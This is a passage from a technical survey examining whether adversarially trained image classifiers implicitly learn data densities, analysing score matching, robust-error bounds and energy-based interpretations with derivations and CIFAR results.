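### Hyvärinen's objective

To test the hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret needed a way to make the implicit density fit the data better or worse. They used score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005. It minimises the mean squared distance between the model's score and the data's:

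J = ½ E‖∇log p_θ(x) − ∇log p(x)‖²

The difficulty is that the data's score is unknown. Expanding the square gives three terms. One involves only the data, so it is a constant, and another is the mean of ½‖∇log p_θ‖², which anyone with the model can compute. The remaining term is −E[∇log p_θ · ∇log p]. Since p∇log p is just ∇p, integration by parts can move the derivative from the unknown density onto the model, as long as the boundary terms vanish. The result is

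J = E[ trace ∇²log p_θ(x) + ½‖∇log p_θ(x)‖² ] + constant

The trace is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each pixel value. When it is strongly negative, the log-density curves downwards around the image, as it does around a peak. A small gradient norm means the image is close to the peak.

A one-dimensional example shows why both terms are necessary. Let the data be normal with mean 0 and variance v, and let the model be normal with mean 0 and variance w. Its score is −x/w, so up to a constant

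J = −1/w + v/(2w²)

This is smallest at w = v, as it should be. Minimising the trace term alone would shrink w to zero, giving an infinitely narrow spike, while minimising the gradient-norm term alone would make w infinite, giving a completely flat density. Gradient-norm regularisation keeps only the gradient-norm term, so by itself it does not fit a density.

The trace is expensive to compute for a network with thousands of inputs. The usual shortcut, Hutchinson's estimator, averages vᵀ∇²z_i v over random vectors v, but it takes two backward passes through the network for each vector. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced it with a cheaper estimate. For a small Gaussian perturbation v with variance σ² in every entry,

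z_i(x + v) − z_i(x) ≈ ∇z_i(x)ᵀv + ½ vᵀ∇²z_i(x) v

The linear term averages to zero and the quadratic term averages to σ²/2 times the trace. Therefore

trace ∇²z_i(x) ≈ h(x) = (2/σ²) E[z_i(x + v) − z_i(x)]

This takes one extra forward pass and no backward pass, but the estimate has higher variance. For a quadratic function, the variance of an estimate from one noisy copy exceeds that of Hutchinson's estimator by 4‖∇z_i‖²/σ², so reducing σ makes the approximation more accurate but noisier. Srinivas and Fleuret expected the extra variance to be tolerable because score matching also keeps the gradient small.

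With this estimate of the trace term, lowering h means making the correct class's logit lower, on average, on noisy copies of an image than on the image itself. A classifier that was merely insensitive off the manifold would not have this property.

On a finite training set the objective has no minimum, because the model can place an ever narrower spike on each training image and send the trace to minus infinity. Adding noise to the inputs is a standard remedy, but it did not work here. Srinivas and Fleuret added a penalty on the square of the estimated trace instead, which gives the full loss

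L(x, i) + λ[ h(x) + ½‖∇z_i(x)‖² + μh(x)² ]

where i is the correct class. They also used a smooth activation function, softplus, because the usual piecewise linear networks have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere.

The stabilising term alters the objective considerably, in ways the paper doesn't discuss. The sum h + μh² is lowest at h = −1/(2μ), which is −5,000 for the main setting of μ = 10⁻⁴. Data spread around a thin surface by noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, in about 3,000 orthogonal directions, would have a trace near −300,000. The stabilised objective therefore favours a much blurrier density than the real one. Squaring an estimate made from one noisy copy also adds, on average, the estimate's variance, which includes 4‖∇z_i‖²/σ², so the stabilising term acts partly as a second gradient penalty.

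Thin data are difficult for score matching in general. *Implicit score matching meets denoising score matching* (2025) proves an error bound for Hyvärinen's objective, but the proof requires a number of samples that grows at least as fast as (1/σ_min)^52, where σ_min is a lower limit on the noise in the data. This condition is sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

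### Four networks on CIFAR-100

Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was a baseline. The second used score matching and the third used gradient-norm regularisation, both with λ = 10⁻³. The fourth used anti-score-matching, which reverses score matching by maximising the trace, up to a ceiling of 1,000, so that noise raises the correct class's logit.

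They then generated images from each network by gradient ascent on a logit, starting from random inputs. None looked realistic, though the images from the score-matched and gradient-regularised networks were smoother and less noisy than the others. To compare the images quantitatively, they used the GAN-test, the percentage of generated images that an independently trained classifier assigns to the intended class.

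| Network | Test accuracy (%) | GAN-test (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 76.60 | 80.07 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |

The visual quality of the networks' gradients roughly matched the GAN-test scores. The score-matched and gradient-regularised networks had the most legible gradients, and the anti-score-matched network had the noisiest. Accuracy can't explain this, because the anti-score-matched network was more accurate than the score-matched one.

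Srinivas and Fleuret also checked the implicit densities directly, using the ratio p_θ(x + η|i)/p_θ(x|i) for Gaussian noise η. The normalizing constant Z cancels, so the ratio is the exponential of the change in the logit. The baseline network assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, which counts against the idea that ordinary training already fits the density well. Anti-score-matching made this worse, while score matching and the gradient penalty improved it.

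In another test they set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy survived. In one version, they used each network's gradients to choose the pixels but always measured accuracy on the same baseline network, so differences in robustness between the networks couldn't affect the outcome. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-regularised networks were better than the baseline's own gradients at finding pixels that the baseline could do without. This suggests the gradients carry information about the images themselves, not only about the network they came from. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

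These results fit the density hypothesis, but they also fit the simpler off-manifold account. Anti-score-matching makes the logit respond strongly to random noise, and nearly all random noise moves an input off the manifold. The off-manifold account would therefore predict noisy gradients from such a network without any assumption about density. In these four networks, a better implicit density always came with lower sensitivity to noise.

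The GAN-test also measures how recognisable an image's class is to a classifier, which is a looser criterion than density. The baseline's noisy images scored 59.47%, far above the 1% expected by chance. As with the Inception Score, transfer between networks lets another classifier recognise a class in an image that looks like noise to people.

### Why the gradient penalty did so well

Srinivas and Fleuret found it surprising that the network trained with a gradient penalty scored higher on the GAN-test than the network trained to fit the density. If fitting the density makes gradients legible, the second network should have done best. They inferred that gradient-regularised networks implicitly model the density, but left open why they would.

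Score matching's lead over the gradient penalty is not secure. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret report score matching at 20 combinations of λ and μ, with GAN-test scores from 0.97 to 85.64. The best, at λ = 10⁻⁵ and μ = 10⁻³, beats the gradient penalty's 80.07 and has an accuracy of 75.37%. One other combination also beats the gradient penalty, while seven fall below the untouched baseline. Scores vary widely between neighbouring settings. At λ = 10⁻⁵, reducing μ in two steps from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ takes the score from 85.64 to 63.96 and then to 78.41. Given this variation, a gap of seven points between two methods is weak evidence that one is better. Picking the best of 20 settings also favours score matching, because the paper gives only one strength for the gradient penalty.

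Still, a penalty with no trace term did about as well as score matching. Cross-entropy stops the penalty from flattening the logits altogether, but only by requiring differences between the classes. In the introduction's three-coordinate example, the logits need to vary only with the signal a, so a gradient penalty would remove any dependence on b and c, even though the class-conditional score includes both. The classifier's gradients would therefore become cleaner while moving away from the score in those coordinates.

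This wouldn't lower its GAN-test score, because ascent on class differences exaggerates the features that distinguish a class, and another classifier recognises those features easily. The legible gradients probably come mostly from the gradient-norm term, which both methods share, and probably don't require a well-fitted density.

The density ratios are weak evidence for implicit density modelling. A logit that ignored the image would give a ratio of exactly 1, which is already better than the baseline. If the density were concentrated near a thin surface, the ratios would be many orders of magnitude below 1.

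Later, larger-scale results also favour an explanation based on the gradient penalty over one based on the density. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that penalising the norm of the loss gradient at unperturbed images was enough to reach near state-of-the-art robustness on ImageNet at the time, and that the gradients resembled the input images. It also reports significant robustness from forcing gradients to concentrate on image edges, with no other regularisation, even though an edge map can closely resemble a photograph without being the score of any distribution.

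Another weakness of score matching as an explanation of gradient ascent is that it compares scores only where there are data. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the learned score is inaccurate where data are scarce. Srinivas and Fleuret started their ascents from random inputs, where the objective barely constrains the gradient. A network could therefore fit the score well near real images and still produce poor pictures from noise. If it produced good pictures, that would show that it generalises well to regions the objective never covered, which the theory doesn't predict.

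### Adversarial training and the true label distribution

Pang and colleagues started from a different problem, the loss of accuracy that usually accompanies adversarial training. Write p*(y|x) for the true probability of label y given an image x, p_θ(y|x) for the network's, and B(x) for the set of allowed perturbed versions of x. In terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, the ordinary robust error is

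R_adv = E[ max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p*(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x′) ) ]

This compares the prediction at the perturbed image with the truth at the original. If the true probability of "cat" falls from 0.7 to 0.6 within the ball, the error counts a network that follows the change as wrong. Pang and colleagues regard this as a mistake in the definition, and compare both distributions at the perturbed image instead:

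R_self = E[ max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p*(·|x′) ‖ p_θ(·|x′) ) ]

They call this the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, which is different from the class-conditional score. The error is zero for a network that outputs the true probabilities.

Optimising R_self directly requires the gradient of the true log-probability, which is the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score. Pang and colleagues tried estimating both scores with a score network. The estimates were good enough for generating images but varied too much to be useful in training a classifier, so Pang and colleagues used a bound instead.

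Replace the KL divergence with any distance D that obeys the triangle inequality, and let

C = E[ max over x′ in B(x) of D( p*(·|x), p*(·|x′) ) ]

C measures how much the true label distribution varies within the perturbation ball. It doesn't depend on the network. The distance between p*(·|x′) and p_θ(·|x′) is at most the distance from p*(·|x′) to p*(·|x) plus the distance from p*(·|x) to p_θ(·|x′). Taking maxima and averages, and then repeating the argument with the terms exchanged, gives their first theorem:

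|R_adv − C| ≤ R_self ≤ R_adv + C

As long as R_adv is well above C, reducing it also forces R_self down. Once R_adv falls below C, the lower bound on R_self becomes C − R_adv, which rises as R_adv keeps falling. Pang and colleagues demonstrated this reversal in a one-dimensional problem with two classes and a known p*, where C was about 0.12. R_self began to increase when R_adv reached roughly that value, although training continued to reduce R_adv. They suggest that this may explain why robust networks overfit if they are trained too long.

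### From the robust error to the gradient

Theorem 4 of Pang and colleagues connects R_self to gradients. It uses the ℓ1 distance, the sum over classes of the absolute differences in probability. Let k be the most probable class at x. The theorem assumes that the network gives k less than its true probability and gives every other class more. Because both sets of probabilities sum to one, the distance is then

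2[ p*(k|x) − p_θ(k|x) ]

To first order, the worst perturbation of length ε increases this by ε times the length of its gradient. Writing R_std for the error without perturbations,

R_self ≈ R_std + 2ε E‖∇p*(k|x) − ∇p_θ(k|x)‖

for a Euclidean ball. (For other balls the norm changes to the dual one.) The extra term is the mismatch between the true gradient and the network's, so reducing it pulls one towards the other. These are gradients of the probability, which equal the posterior gradient multiplied by the probability.

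Networks do not train on R_self, however, and the same expansion of the ordinary robust error gives a different result. There only p_θ changes with the perturbation, so

R_adv ≈ R_std + 2ε E‖∇p_θ(k|x)‖

With two classes, C is approximately 2ε E‖∇p*(k|x)‖. Pang and colleagues do not write out these last two formulas, but the formulas show the limits of the argument clearly. Adversarial training penalises the length of the network's gradient, and C measures the average length of the true gradient.

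Suppose, for example, that the two-class network is exactly right at every data point, that ε is 0.1, and that the true gradient always has length 0.6. Then C is 0.12. The network's gradient affects the two errors as follows:

| Network's gradient | R_adv | R_self |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right direction, length 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Right direction, length 0.6 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Right direction, length 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
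| At a right angle, length 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.12 |

Shortening an overlong gradient improves the match until R_adv reaches C, and further shortening worsens it. When R_adv is below C, the network's gradients must be shorter on average than the true ones. Reaching C doesn't guarantee a match, because a gradient of the same length as the true one but at right angles to it gives the same R_adv as a perfect match. Even in the favourable range, the upper bound on R_self never drops below C, which is the value of R_self for a network with zero gradient.

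The gradient's direction has to come from R_std. A network with the right probabilities at every point of the data manifold also has the right derivatives along the manifold, and the penalty on gradient length then removes the component orthogonal to it. This would leave the tangent component of the true posterior gradient, much as the off-manifold account proposes. It wouldn't recover the class-conditional score, which also has a component that points back towards the manifold, orthogonal to the tangent space.

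Pang and colleagues remark that the assumption about over- and underestimated classes is trivially true if one replaces p* with a one-hot label, which gives the correct class probability 1 and the others 0, as in ordinary supervised learning. But if the label is certain throughout the ball, p*(k|x) is constant and its gradient is zero. The theorem then describes a network matching a zero gradient, which contains no image. C is also zero, so R_self equals R_adv and the new definition has no effect.

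For soft labels, the assumption is a real restriction, except with two classes, where reversing the signs doesn't change the length of the mismatch. When there are more classes, the network may underestimate several at once, and the term then involves the gradient of their combined probability.

No one knows p* for photographs, so it is hard to say how trained networks compare with C, but the CIFAR-10 results in Pang and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training withstood a strong set of attacks on 48.39% of test images. On each of the other images, the network gave the correct class at most half the probability after the attack. If the true labels are certain, each failure has an ℓ1 distance of at least 1, so R_adv is at least 0.516 on the test set. If the labels are certain throughout the ball, C is also near zero, and R_self would then be at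 least about 0.5. The bound still favours further training at that point, but with an R_self that large, the network is far from matching p*.

There is little evidence that the gradients do match. In the one-dimensional example, the mismatch term decreased until R_self had fallen below C. For ImageNet, Pang and colleagues plotted the 10% of pixels with the largest derivatives in an adversarially trained network, and saw shapes. They improved the accuracy of robust networks by replacing the KL divergence with squared error, but accuracy doesn't measure the direction of gradients. They describe the matching as analogous to score matching, not identical to it, because p(y|x) sums to one over labels and isn't a normalised density over images. Another of their theorems, on training with Gaussian noise, does involve the class-conditional score and belongs with the denoising account.

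Accurate probabilities do not guarantee accurate gradients. *DiffRatio* (2025) points out that when a classifier distinguishes real images from generated ones, its log-odds can converge to the true log-density ratio without their input gradients converging to the difference in scores. This can happen because a small, rapid ripple in the output barely changes its value but can dominate its derivative. The gradients do converge if they are also sufficiently regular around each point. Robust training discourages such ripples, so it could plausibly improve gradients by making them better reflect probabilities that are already accurate. This is a weaker claim than saying that robust training teaches the network a density.

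### Comparisons with diffusion models

The direct way to test the score hypothesis is to compare a robust network's gradients with a score from somewhere else. Srinivas and colleagues believed they were the first to do this quantitatively. They took the score from a diffusion model's denoiser D(x, σ), using the formula

∇log p(x, σ) = (D(x, σ) − x)/σ²

with σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 1.2 on a 64-by-64 version of ImageNet. The peak in similarity at intermediate robustness, which they found on CIFAR-10, also appeared on the reduced ImageNet. On full-size ImageNet, using networks that others had already trained, similarity rose with robustness.

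This is evidence that robust gradients resemble the score, but the hypothesis claims more than that. Srinivas and colleagues used a perceptual similarity measure based on another network's internal activations. Hyvärinen's objective is much stricter, since it is zero only if the gradient and the score have the same length and direction at every image. Because the score was only a stand-in for the Bayes-optimal gradient, the result also doesn't distinguish between the logit-gradient and posterior-gradient versions of the claim.

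Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with newer networks since 2025, though several papers have tested something close to it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared the internal representations of robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with those of a diffusion model, and found that more robust classifiers tended to have representations more similar to the diffusion model's. Many of the best classifiers had trained on large numbers of synthetic images, which might itself produce the similarity. The paper also suggests that higher accuracy on clean images might be responsible. Whatever the cause, networks with similar representations need not have similar input gradients.

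*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) examined classifier gradients at the successive noise levels a diffusion model passes through as it generates an image. A robust classifier's gradients changed gradually from one step to the next, while an ordinary classifier's were unstable. Stability makes gradients useful for steering a diffusion model, and a good estimate of the score should be stable. But many other smooth functions should be stable too, and the experiment did not compare the gradients with the score, so it does not show that robust gradients estimate the score.

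Other recent work builds the score into training. *TASER* (2026) regularises a CIFAR-10 classifier using the score of a fixed, pretrained diffusion model, and measures the effect on robustness. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) combines adversarial training of a classifier with a separate loss that adds a little Gaussian noise to an input and trains the gradient to point against the noise, back towards the data. The use of this extra loss is only weak evidence that adversarial training doesn't reliably produce that direction by itself, because the designers may simply have wanted a better gradient than adversarial training gives.

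## Classifiers read as energy-based models

Score matching constrains a network's gradients only where there are data, so it can't explain why gradient ascent from noise produces a recognizable picture. Energy-based training covers more of the space because it searches, often starting from noise, for images to which the model gives a high density. It then lowers the density there and raises it at real images. Several papers argue that adversarial training does something similar by accident.

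### Label energy and image energy

An energy is a negative unnormalised log-density, so low energy means high probability. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, took the reading of logits as log-densities and defined one energy for an image with a label and another for the image alone. (In this section E is an energy, not an average.)

E(x, y) = −z_y(x)

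E(x) = −log Σ_j exp z_j(x)

The image energy E(x) comes from adding up the unnormalised densities of all the labels. Cross-entropy is the label energy minus the image energy:

L(x, y) = E(x, y) − E(x)

Suppose the logits are 8, 2 and 0 and the first class is correct. The label energy is −8, the image energy is about −8.003, and the loss is 0.003. Adding 5 to every logit lowers both energies by 5 and leaves the loss unchanged, but the image is now 148 times as probable under the implicit density. It is therefore a separate question whether the classification loss determines the image energy at all.

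In practice, the image energy of an ordinary classifier does carry information. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, use it to measure uncertainty. One network had confidences of 1.0 and 0.998 on two CIFAR-100 images, although it ranked the correct label 27th for the second. The negative image energies were much further apart, at 32.49 and 14.08. But the gradients of ordinary networks look like noise, so an informative energy does not guarantee an informative energy gradient.

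### Training with Langevin samples

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a classifier to fit the joint density of images and labels, and called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. The log-density splits into log p(y|x), which cross-entropy handles, and log p(x), whose gradient with respect to the weights θ is

∇_θ log p_θ(x) = ⟨∇_θ E(x′)⟩ − ∇_θ E(x)

The angle brackets stand for an average over images x′ drawn from the model's density. Following this gradient lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the model's samples, called negative samples. If the model gives low energy to some kind of static, sampling will produce it and training will raise its energy.

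To draw the samples, Grathwohl and colleagues used Langevin dynamics, which repeats the step

x ← x − α∇E(x) + √(2α) ξ

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. With small enough steps and a long enough run, the images come to follow the model's density. JEM takes shortcuts. Each training iteration runs only 20 steps, mostly continuing from a store of 10,000 earlier samples and restarting from uniform noise 5% of the time. The step size is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, whereas the formula requires √2, about 140 times as much. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the two separately biases the sampler. With so little noise the procedure approximates sampling from the density raised to the power 20,000, so in practice it is close to plain gradient ascent on log p(x).

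JEM's samples are less surprising than a robust classifier's because JEM's training repeatedly runs a process very like gradient ascent from noise and penalises the results wherever they differ from real images. Adversarial training only uses images close to the data.

On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of test images correctly, against 95.8% for a standard network of similar design. Its samples had an Inception Score of 8.76 and a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 38.4, but these figures come from the 10% of samples that JEM classified most confidently. Training runs also regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them with lower learning rates or more regularisation.

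### How robust JEM turned out to be

Grathwohl and colleagues found that JEM was considerably more robust than an ordinary network, but less robust than an adversarially trained one at many attack budgets. Running one or ten sampling steps from the input before classification made JEM more robust still, even when the attacker could differentiate through those steps.

They also started from noise and used gradient ascent to raise each network's probability of "car" above 90%. The result was unstructured noise for the ordinary network, somewhat structured but unrealistic images for the adversarially trained one, and images with visible car features for JEM. Density training can therefore make gradient ascent produce recognisable features without adversarial examples.

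JEM appeared less robust in later tests. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, attacked the published network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, and reduced its accuracy to 6.11%. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, report 4.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. An ordinary network gets almost nothing right under either attack, so JEM did gain some robustness, but its images are far more recognisable than its robustness to changes of this size would suggest.

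An earlier energy-based model was more robust at this budget but was a poor classifier. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports 49.6% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and strong resistance to attack without adversarial training. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that the attacker in those tests had no access to the gradients of the model's refinement steps. Zhu and colleagues list the model's robust accuracy as 32.19%.

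### Energy surfaces around a photograph

Zhu and colleagues made the stronger claim that adversarial training shapes the energy much as training a generative model would. They plotted the label energy around one CIFAR-10 photograph along two random directions. In an ordinary network the surface was steep, and the photograph had higher energy than a region off to one side. In an adversarially trained network the surface was flatter and lower, but its lowest region was still not centred on the photograph.

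They also tracked the energies through 50 epochs of adversarial training. The attack raised an image's label energy, and the weight update that followed lowered the label energy of the attacked image. The update's effect on the image energy fluctuated around zero.

Zhu and colleagues concluded that energy-based and adversarial training produce similar energy surfaces in opposite ways. Energy-based training finds low-energy samples and raises their energy, while adversarial training finds high-energy images near the data and lowers their energy. Both leave real images in a smooth, low-energy region, and descending the gradient of the label energy should lead there. On this reading, adversarial examples act as additional data rather than as negative samples.

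That covers only half of energy-based training, which lowers the energy near the data and raises it elsewhere. Lowering the energy only near photographs can leave other low-energy regions far from the data, where an ascent from noise could end up. Flatness is also a doubtful sign of a good density, because near a thin data manifold the true energy rises steeply in almost any random direction. The flat surface in the plots fits the off-manifold account better.

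Zhu and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the attack with random noise, which also raises the energy but less efficiently. Classifiers trained with weak noise did not produce recognisable images. Those trained with the strongest noise produced recognisable cars, birds and ships, although the networks had almost the same accuracy on clean images.

### Joint energy adversarial training

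The same paper proposes a training method, JEAT, that works on the energies directly. The attack raises only the label energy, and the loss at the attacked image x_adv is

L(x_adv, y) + E(x_adv) − E(x̃)

where x̃ is a Langevin sample. Minimising this lowers the image energy of the adversarial example and raises that of the Langevin sample, so the adversarial example takes the place of the real image.

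JEAT's samples had an Inception Score of 8.80 and an FID of 38.24, against 7.50 and 60.90 for ordinary adversarial training. The FID is almost the same as JEM's. JEAT's accuracy was 85.16% on clean images and 30.55% under the 20-step attack, where JEM's was only 6.11%. The abstract claims state-of-the-art robustness, which is hard to reconcile with that 30.55%, since Jiang and colleagues measured 55.08% for ordinary adversarial training under a similar attack.

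As further evidence, Zhu and colleagues evaluated Hyvärinen's score-matching objective on the label energy of four networks. Lower values should mean a better match to the score of the data:

| Network | Score-matching objective |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary | 6.97 |
| Adversarially trained | 2.83 |
| JEM | 0.330 |
| JEAT | 0.023 |

The networks' ordering fits their explanation, but the values of the score-matching loss, where lower is better, do not. An energy that ignores the image has no gradient or curvature, so its loss is 0. The true density's loss is −½ times the mean squared length of the gradient of its log-density, which is negative and, for data near a thin surface, very large in magnitude. By this measure, all four networks fit the data worse than a constant energy would, and JEAT does best because its energy is the closest to constant.

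### An attack step and a Langevin step

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, give adversarial examples the opposite role. In their account, an attack is a biased way of sampling from the model, so adversarial examples can serve as negative samples. They compare the two kinds of step, leaving aside the rescaling of gradients and the projection back into the permitted ball:

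Langevin: x ← x − α∇E(x) + √(2α) ξ

Attack: x ← x − α∇E(x) + α∇E(x, y)

The update steps of the adversarial attack and Langevin sampling both contain −α∇E(x), which lowers the image energy. The attack also raises the energy of the correct label. The attack starts from a photograph instead of noise, stays within a distance ε of it and adds no noise.

Having a term in common means less than it seems to, because the label term can cancel it. Take the introduction's three-coordinate example, with signal a, distractor b and off-manifold coordinate c, and suppose the logits equal the true log-densities. At the point (2, 1, 0.1), with noise variance 0.25, the terms are

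−∇E(x) ≈ (−0.005, −0.8, −0.4)

∇E(x, y) = (0, 0.8, 0.4)

A Langevin step moves b towards its typical value and c back towards the manifold. An attack step uses only the sum, (−0.005, 0, 0), which points from one class to the other. Whatever the classes have in common cancels in that sum, including the pull towards the manifold that a sampler needs to turn noise into an image.

Even so, attacks on trained networks can greatly lower the image energy. Beadini and Masi (2022) reported this, and *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) extended the measurements to a range of attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy produced images with far lower energy, and therefore higher probability under the model, than real ones.

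This probably has little to do with sampling. Once a wrong class dominates, the image energy is roughly minus that class's logit, and the attack can keep increasing the loss by raising that logit, which lowers the image energy further. Measurements by Mirza and colleagues fit this explanation. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the margin between logits, produced images whose energy distribution overlapped that of real images, so an attack can fool a network without lowering the image energy.

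An attack towards a chosen class t reverses both signs:

x ← x − α∇E(x, t) + α∇E(x)

A targeted attack step lowers the energy of the target label and raises the image energy. Mirza and colleagues observed such a rise for a targeted attack from the AutoAttack set. This is awkward for the energy-based account, because Santurkar and colleagues used the same kind of step to synthesize the best-known images from a robust classifier. Part of that step lowers the image's density under the classifier's implicit model.

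Zhu and colleagues dropped the image-energy term and judged the resulting pictures better. Wang and colleagues tried both dropping it and reversing its sign, using the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Santurkar and colleagues:

| Image-energy term | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raises image energy (targeted attack) | 9.26 | 56.72 |
| Absent | 9.77 | 56.26 |
| Lowers image energy | 9.80 | 55.91 |

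The improvements are in the direction the energy account predicts, but FID changes by less than one point. When the target class dominates the logits, ∇E(x) and ∇E(x, t) are nearly equal, so lowering both energies amounts to taking a larger step in almost the same direction. If the image energy added much information about what photographs look like, using it should have helped more.

### What adversarial training leaves out

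To connect the weight update with density fitting, Wang and colleagues start from the likelihood of a real image x with label y. Let x̂ be a sample from the model and ŷ a label drawn from the model's prediction for x̂. On average, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is ∇_θE(x̂, ŷ) − ∇_θE(x, y). Adding and subtracting ∇_θE(x̂, y) splits this into two brackets:

[∇_θE(x̂, y) − ∇_θE(x, y)] + [∇_θE(x̂, ŷ) − ∇_θE(x̂, y)]

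Averaging over ŷ turns ∇_θE(x̂, ŷ) into ∇_θE(x̂), so the right-hand bracket is −∇_θL(x̂, y). If x̂ is an adversarial version of x, this is the update that adversarial training makes.

The first of two approximations is to treat adversarial examples as samples from the model. Algebraically, x̂ can depend on x, but the adversarial examples for all the training images would together need to follow the model's density. They lie within ε of photographs, and the model's samples would lie there only if the model already fitted the data well.

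The other approximation is more serious. Adversarial training drops the left-hand bracket, which Wang and colleagues call the consistency gradient. This term lowers the energy of the real image and raises that of the negative sample under the same label, which would make photographs more probable than other images. Adversarial training keeps the right-hand bracket, the classifying part of the likelihood gradient. That term compares only different labels for one image, so an equal change in every label's energy cancels out.

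Wang and colleagues use the same decomposition to explain why ordinary classifiers generate poor images. Replacing the model's samples with real images turns the update into ordinary cross-entropy training, so training no longer compares real images with negative samples. Adversarial training also removes this comparison. It differs from ordinary training in where it teaches the network to tell labels apart, which matters for robustness but doesn't amount to fitting a density.

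Wang and colleagues suggest that a variant called TRADES makes up for the missing bracket. TRADES adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the predictions for the clean and the attacked image. They argue that if the predictions agree, the label energies agree too. This doesn't follow, because the two images can have equal predictions even if all their logits differ by the same constant. The penalty also doesn't favour the real image over the attacked one, whereas the likelihood gradient would.

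They also adversarially trained encoders without labels, teaching them to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph. They then generated images by spreading a batch of starting points apart in the space of representations. The larger encoder reached an Inception Score of 9.61 and an FID of 40.25, better than the supervised network's FID of 55.91. Robust training can evidently produce image-like gradients without class labels. However, the sampling method mattered a great deal, as a method based on projected gradient descent gave an FID of 137.68 with the same encoder.

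### Energies that training brings together

Mirza and colleagues argue that an untargeted adversarial example resembles a negative sample because its image energy is too low. In their account, adversarial training must compensate by bringing the energies of real and attacked images together, which smooths the energy surface.

During ordinary adversarial training, the energies E(x) and E(x*), where x* is the attacked version of x, stayed close at first, then diverged sharply when the error on attacked test images began to rise. With TRADES, the difference E(x) − E(x*) stayed almost constant throughout training. Across eight published robust networks, with robust accuracies from 49.25% to 70.69%, the more robust ones generally had a smaller difference with less spread.

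To explain TRADES, Mirza and colleagues rewrote its penalty in terms of energies:

KL = Σ_k p(k|x) [E(x*, k) − E(x, k)] + E(x) − E(x*)

This identity is exact. TRADES doesn't directly require the image energies to match, although the last two terms appear to involve the measured difference. Lowering every label energy at x* by 5 reduces the sum by 5 and increases −E(x*) by 5, so the penalty stays the same. The agreement between image energies in trained networks is therefore a real finding, and Mirza and colleagues say that adversarial training does not explicitly enforce it. Replacing negative samples with adversarial examples is less rigorously justified here than in Wang and colleagues' derivation, because the justification comes from measured energies rather than a likelihood.

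Networks with smoother energies did not reliably generate better images. Mirza and colleagues generated images with several of the networks, starting from random combinations of each class's principal components (the main patterns of variation among its images). Among networks trained against small changes to every pixel, the most robust had the worst FID, 97.38, while a much less robust one from ordinary adversarial training scored 72.15. Among those trained against changes of limited Euclidean size, the more robust network scored better, with 30.74 against 45.19.

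The starting point had a larger effect than any of this. When sampling started from random noise, the most robust network reached an Inception Score of only 1.82 and an FID of 357.21, compared with 7.18 and 64.98 when it started from a normal distribution fitted to each class. These runs were short, and short runs can miss the high-density regions of even a good density model. But a start fitted to the class already supplies the colours and rough layout of an image, so much of the realism may come from the starting point. A follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025), reports a trade-off between image quality and variety when robust classifiers are used as generators.

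The energies helped improve robustness. Mirza and colleagues found that models tended to overfit low-energy training images, so they gave high-energy ones more weight. On CIFAR-100, a model trained with one version of this method classified 25.63% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 24.29% for TRADES. On CIFAR-10, the gain was only 0.29 percentage points.

### One network for classification, robustness and generation

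Combining adversarial training with explicit density training helps, which suggests that adversarial training alone does not shape the energy as a generative model's training does. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) reports that adding adversarial training to a joint energy model improves stability, robustness and sample quality. Jiang and colleagues compared the energies of real, adversarial and generated images. In adversarially trained networks, real and adversarial images had similar energies, but generated images did not match them nearly as well as in joint energy models. The joint models, however, had a wide gap between the energies of real and adversarial images.

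Their method, EB-JDAT, is meant to align all three. It combines cross-entropy on adversarial examples, Langevin samples as in JEM, and a new term that finds a high-energy image near each photograph and reduces the energy gap between the two. As described, this term again lowers the energy of adversarial examples. But the printed update formulas give them the same sign as the Langevin samples, whose energy should rise, so the formulas conflict with the description.

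Removing parts of the method shows what each contributes on CIFAR-10:

| Training terms | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial cross-entropy only | 88.95 | 62.96 | 173.53 |
| With the adversarial energy gap | 89.84 | 64.69 | 42.57 |
| With the gap and Langevin samples | 90.37 | 64.61 | 39.67 |

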